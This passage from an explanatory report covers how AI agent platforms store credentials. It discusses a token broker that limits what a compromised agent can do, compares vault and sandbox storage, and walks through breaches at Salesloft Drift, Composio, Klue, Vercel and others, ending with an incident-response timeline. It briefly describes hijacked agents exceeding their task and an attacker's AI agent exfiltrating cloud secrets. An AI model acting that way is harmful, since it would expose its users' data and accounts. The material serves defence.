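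The study compared a custom broker of about 160 lines of code with a setup in which every agent holds the same broad token. In 2,000 simulated handovers, a compromised second agent could perform all 8,100 possible actions with the broad token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each broker check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

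The figure of 1.5 depends on how small the researchers made the tasks. It is evidence that the broker enforced the limits, but not that a real company would set them so tightly. Someone has to decide that the second agent needs one contract rather than the whole folder. If the main agent's model decides, an attacker can influence the request, although the broker will never grant more access than the main agent already has.

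The broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens and withstood 11 more deliberate attacks. The random tokens are a weak test, because any sound signature scheme would reject them. In another test, an attacker who could pose as the second agent's program successfully used a stolen token. Binding a token to one program therefore helps only if the system can reliably identify that program.

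Dantuluri and Sundi did not connect the broker to a live model or any of the frameworks, and they have not released its code. They report that it blocks confused-deputy attacks, but it does so only when the attack requires access outside the agent's grant. A hijacked agent that is allowed to read Hillside's contract and send email can still send the contract to the wrong person.

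## When the credential store is breached

A vault reduces the number of places that hold each secret, but it puts many secrets behind one service. Suppose the booking-software company grows to ten agents, each with one connection and one key. The company can put each key in its agent's sandbox or keep all ten keys in a vault.

| What the attacker controls | Ten keys in ten sandboxes | Ten keys in one vault |
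|---|---|---|
| One agent | Reads one key | Reads no key, but can use that agent's connection |
| The vault | There is no vault | Reads all ten keys |

Let a be the probability that an attacker takes over any given agent within a year, and v the probability that an attacker breaks into the vault in the same period. On average the company loses 10a keys a year with the sandboxes and 10v with the vault, so the vault is better if v is smaller than a. v is probably smaller, because the agents read strangers' text every day. With invented values of 10% for a and 1% for v, the average loss falls from one key a year to a tenth of a key.

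Losing all ten keys in one year is more likely with the vault, however. The chance is v, or one in a hundred, with the vault and a¹⁰, or one in ten billion, with the sandboxes if the break-ins are independent. They rarely are, because ten agents on the same software share the same flaws, so the real difference is smaller.

A vault that serves many customers is also worth more effort to an attacker. Kenney and colleagues conclude that because hosted agent platforms concentrate credentials, they need rotation, revocation, narrow scopes and audit logs as basic features.

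### Hugging Face in 2024

Hugging Face hosts AI models and small web applications called Spaces, and developers can store secrets in their Spaces. In its *Space secrets leak disclosure*, which BTW Media dates to 31 May 2024, the company reported unauthorized access to the Spaces platform and said it suspected that the intruder could have reached "a subset" of the secrets, but gave no number. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* also describes the number of affected users as unconfirmed.

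The case supports only the claim that a hosted AI platform found an intruder near its secret store and treated the contents as possibly exposed. No model revealed a credential, and Kenney and colleagues point out that the disclosure does not establish that anyone took every secret or misused any of them.

Hugging Face revoked some of its own tokens that developers had stored in Spaces and emailed the owners. It could not revoke keys that other companies had issued, so it advised users to replace any key or token. It also put Spaces secrets under a key management service and removed organisation-wide tokens, which made it easier to trace who had done what.

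### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn visitors into sales contacts. Its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records, and often to other services. Drift's owner, Salesloft, therefore held OAuth tokens for all these connections.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give Google's account of the theft. Salesloft's later statements, which The Hacker News (2025) reported, add how it began:

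1. From March to June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user.
2. The attacker then entered Drift's systems at Amazon's cloud service and took customers' tokens.
3. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. On 9 August the attacker also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.
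4. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.
5. On 28 August, Google confirmed the theft of tokens for Drift's email feature. Google revoked those tokens and disconnected Drift from Google Workspace, and Salesforce blocked Drift.

CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account or reached the tokens at Amazon. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed an impact. Neither figure is a count of companies that lost data.

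Customers had little chance to react in the first week. According to Krebs on Security's *The Ongoing Fallout from a Breach at AI Chatbot Maker Salesloft* (2025), Salesloft asked them on 20 August to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not tell them that someone had already stolen the tokens. Six days later, Google published its first advisory, which repeated Salesloft's assurance that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. Two days after that, Google told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. The stolen tokens included ones for hundreds of services, among them Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

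Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the records, the attacker searched them for Amazon keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Revoking Drift's tokens ended access through Drift but had no effect on any password the attacker had found in a support record. Customers had to find and replace those secrets themselves.

### Breaches in 2026

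Composio sells ready-made connections between AI agents and outside services, so its breach in May 2026 is the closest match to the booking company's situation. According to Composio (2026), the attacker got into an internal AI tool that monitored connections and reported failures. From there, the attacker reached the systems that repair connections automatically, registered malicious tool definitions and executed code in the sandbox where Composio runs its customers' tool calls.

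The attacker obtained 5,001 GitHub connections, 12 Gmail connections and 29 others, most of which were Composio's own test accounts. Composio says this was about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies that it held around 1.7 million. It does not say how many organisations were affected. The attacker probably also had access to a cache containing 5,241 of the API keys that customers use to log in to Composio.

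Composio revoked the leaked connections, then every user's GitHub token, then OAuth tokens for around 100 services. On 23 May it began deleting every customer API key created before the previous night, which broke the products of customers who had not yet replaced theirs. It could not revoke most of the API keys that users had pasted in from elsewhere, so it asked users to revoke them and alerted more than 50 service providers.

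The attacker also used Gmail tokens belonging to some Composio employees to collect emailed login links and enter other internal systems.

Before the breach, Composio's interface let customers turn off the masking of secrets. With masking off, a request for a connection returned its access token in readable form, so a thief with a customer's API key could presumably have collected tokens this way. After the breach, Composio changed the interface to hide access tokens regardless of the setting.

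In June, attackers stole customers' OAuth tokens from Klue, a market intelligence platform. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) relays the account of Huntress, a security company among the victims. The attackers logged in on 11 June with an API credential that Klue had created for an abandoned prototype and never revoked. They then added code to Klue's servers that collected tokens for Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and other services. Encryption at rest does not protect tokens from such code.

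Klue removed the code and sent customers a general alert on 13 June. Three days later, Huntress learned that it was affected when its staff received extortion emails. Salesforce disconnected Klue's app on 17 June. Only Huntress had come forward as a victim by 19 June, so the total number of victims is unknown.

Hiding secrets from the interface seems to have limited a breach at the hosting company Vercel. A Vercel employee had connected a small AI tool, Context.ai, to a work Google account. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that an attacker who had broken into Context.ai used a stolen token to take over that account, then read some of the settings that Vercel's customers store for their applications. Vercel encrypts all of these settings, but customers can also mark a setting as "sensitive", which makes it write-only. The attacker reached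 only settings not marked this way, and Vercel described the affected customers as a "limited subset".

OpenCode Console stores a team's keys for AI models and makes requests with them, so team members never see the keys. In October 2026 an attacker entered an old system that the company was shutting down. Hiding the keys from team members did not protect the keys from someone who could read the store. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users. According to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, some developers reported unauthorized charges of more than $1,000, and Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they considered compromised.

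### Deleting, rotating, revoking and expiring

Deleting a connection does not necessarily disable its secret, though people often delete one believing that it does. Whether a stolen copy still works depends on the service that issued the secret.

| What happens | Effect on the platform | Does a stolen copy still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes the credential | The platform loses its copy | Yes |
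| Someone rotates it | The platform uses a new secret | Yes, until the service cancels the old one |
| Someone revokes it | The platform's copy stops working | No |
| It expires | The platform needs a new token | No, but a stolen refresh token may get a new one |

Deleting a credential at OpenAI neither revokes the token nor stops a running session, so the customer's own application must do both. Composio also warns its customers, "Rotate, don't just delete." Anthropic lets customers archive a credential as well as delete it. Archiving erases the secret but keeps a record that it existed, so it is better than deletion after a theft, when an investigator may need that record.

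Even revocation can fail. Google refuses some requests from a platform to revoke a token, for instance if a company's administrator approved the app for the whole organisation. Composio reports that such a token keeps working until the administrator removes the app in Google's console. On some services, revoking a refresh token also leaves the access tokens issued from it working until they expire.

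### Replacing a secret while agents are running

When Anthropic introduced stored environment variables, it announced that running sessions would use a changed key "on their next call", but its November 2026 documentation does not specify how often the periodic lookups happen, so an agent may keep using the old key for a while. In October 2026, OpenAI still required a new session for a changed sandbox secret to take effect. Its documentation does not specify whether a running session picks up a new credential for an MCP server.

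These differences mainly affect how soon the agent can work again. A thief loses access when the issuing service revokes the old secret, whichever value the session holds.

Anthropic's rules are less clear about how archiving a whole vault affects running sessions. Archiving removes the secrets and causes new sessions to fail, while "running sessions continue". But Anthropic also states that archiving a credential takes effect in running sessions. A running session may therefore continue but lose its connections at the next credential lookup. In an emergency, a customer should stop the session directly.

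### A stolen mailbox token, hour by hour

Suppose a thief breaks into the platform's vault at 2 a.m. on a Monday and copies the access token and refresh token for the booking company's shared mailbox. This vault, like Anthropic's, can also hold the client secret the platform needs to use the refresh token, and the thief copies that too.

| Time | What the company does | What the thief can still do |
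|---|---|---|
| Monday, 02:00 | Nobody has noticed anything | Read the whole mailbox and send mail from it |
| 09:00 | A customer asks about an odd email. The administrator finds requests from an unknown address in the mail provider's log | The same |
| 09:20 | She removes the platform's access in the provider's own console | Use what is already downloaded, but not the mailbox |
| 09:30 | She stops all agent sessions and pauses scheduled ones | Use the company's other stored keys, if the vault lost those too |
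| 10:00 | She revokes the other keys in the vault | Use passwords and reset links from old emails |
| 11:00 | She and an engineer start on the logs and replace secrets they find in the mailbox | Use copied customer data for fraud |
| Wednesday | The platform confirms that the intruder is gone, and she reconnects the mailbox | The same |

The administrator should revoke the token before stopping the sessions because the thief can use a copied token without them. The sessions still have to stop, since an intruder in the platform may have started some or given instructions to others. The administrator should also test that the old token no longer works. Hyperagent, whose agent platform used Composio, reports in *Composio Security Incident* (2026) that it disabled the connections and then checked for itself that Composio's revocations had taken effect.

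Safeguard, a security company, advises creating replacement keys before revoking the old ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This avoids an interruption, and it makes sense if a key may have leaked but shows no sign of misuse. Here, someone is reading the mailbox, so revoking the old key first would stop the thief sooner. Support staff can answer email by hand until Wednesday.

If Klue's customers had reconnected while the malicious code was still running, it would have collected their new tokens as well.

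The log review should start from the earliest time the intruder could have entered, which may be well before the strange email. The mail provider's log should show which messages the thief opened, if the provider records that. The agent platform's log shows what the company's own agents did, so requests that appear only in the provider's log probably came from the thief. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* recommends also looking for new keys, accounts and permissions, which intruders often create to get back in later. The company may also have to notify the data protection authority and the dental practices whose patients' details were in the mailbox.

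### How expiry and separation change the damage

A thief can use a token until it expires or someone revokes it, whichever comes first. If L is the time left before expiry and R is the time until revocation, the thief has

access time = min(L, R).

In the example, R is 7 hours and 20 minutes. If the thief had taken only an access token that lasts an hour, access would have ended by three o'clock, before anyone arrived at work. The refresh token and the client secret together give the thief access for the full 7 hours and 20 minutes. An API key that never expires gives access until someone notices, which took three weeks at METR.

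A token that expires in an hour can still give an attacker enough time. In a case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an attacker's AI agent searched GitHub for leaked secrets, found one and used it to log in to a company's cloud account. Within five minutes of starting the search, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's secret store, according to Help Net Security. When some of its requests failed, it corrected them in about 28 seconds. Short-lived tokens therefore protect best against thieves who are slow to use what they steal, and against old copies in logs and backups.

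A service can also restrict where a secret works. After its breach, Composio limited each organisation's existing API keys to the internet addresses the organisation had used in the preceding two weeks, so that a copied key would not work from any other address. The keys also stopped working for customers whose addresses changed, for example because they used a VPN.

Separate credentials help if the thief gets only one of them. If the company used a single Google token for both its mailbox and its files, a thief who stole it could reach both, and revoking it would cut off the agent's access to both. With two tokens, a thief who stole only the mailbox token couldn't reach the files, and the agent could keep reading them while the company responded to the breach.

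That advantage disappears when both tokens are in the vault that the thief opened. The company could instead split its ten keys evenly between two vaults from different suppliers. If each vault has the same 1% chance of a breach, and the breaches are independent, the average loss remains a tenth of a key a year. The chance of losing at least five keys rises from 1% to about 2%, while the chance of losing all ten falls from 1% to 0.01%. The administrator would then have to watch two suppliers' security notices and keep two lists of connections up to date.
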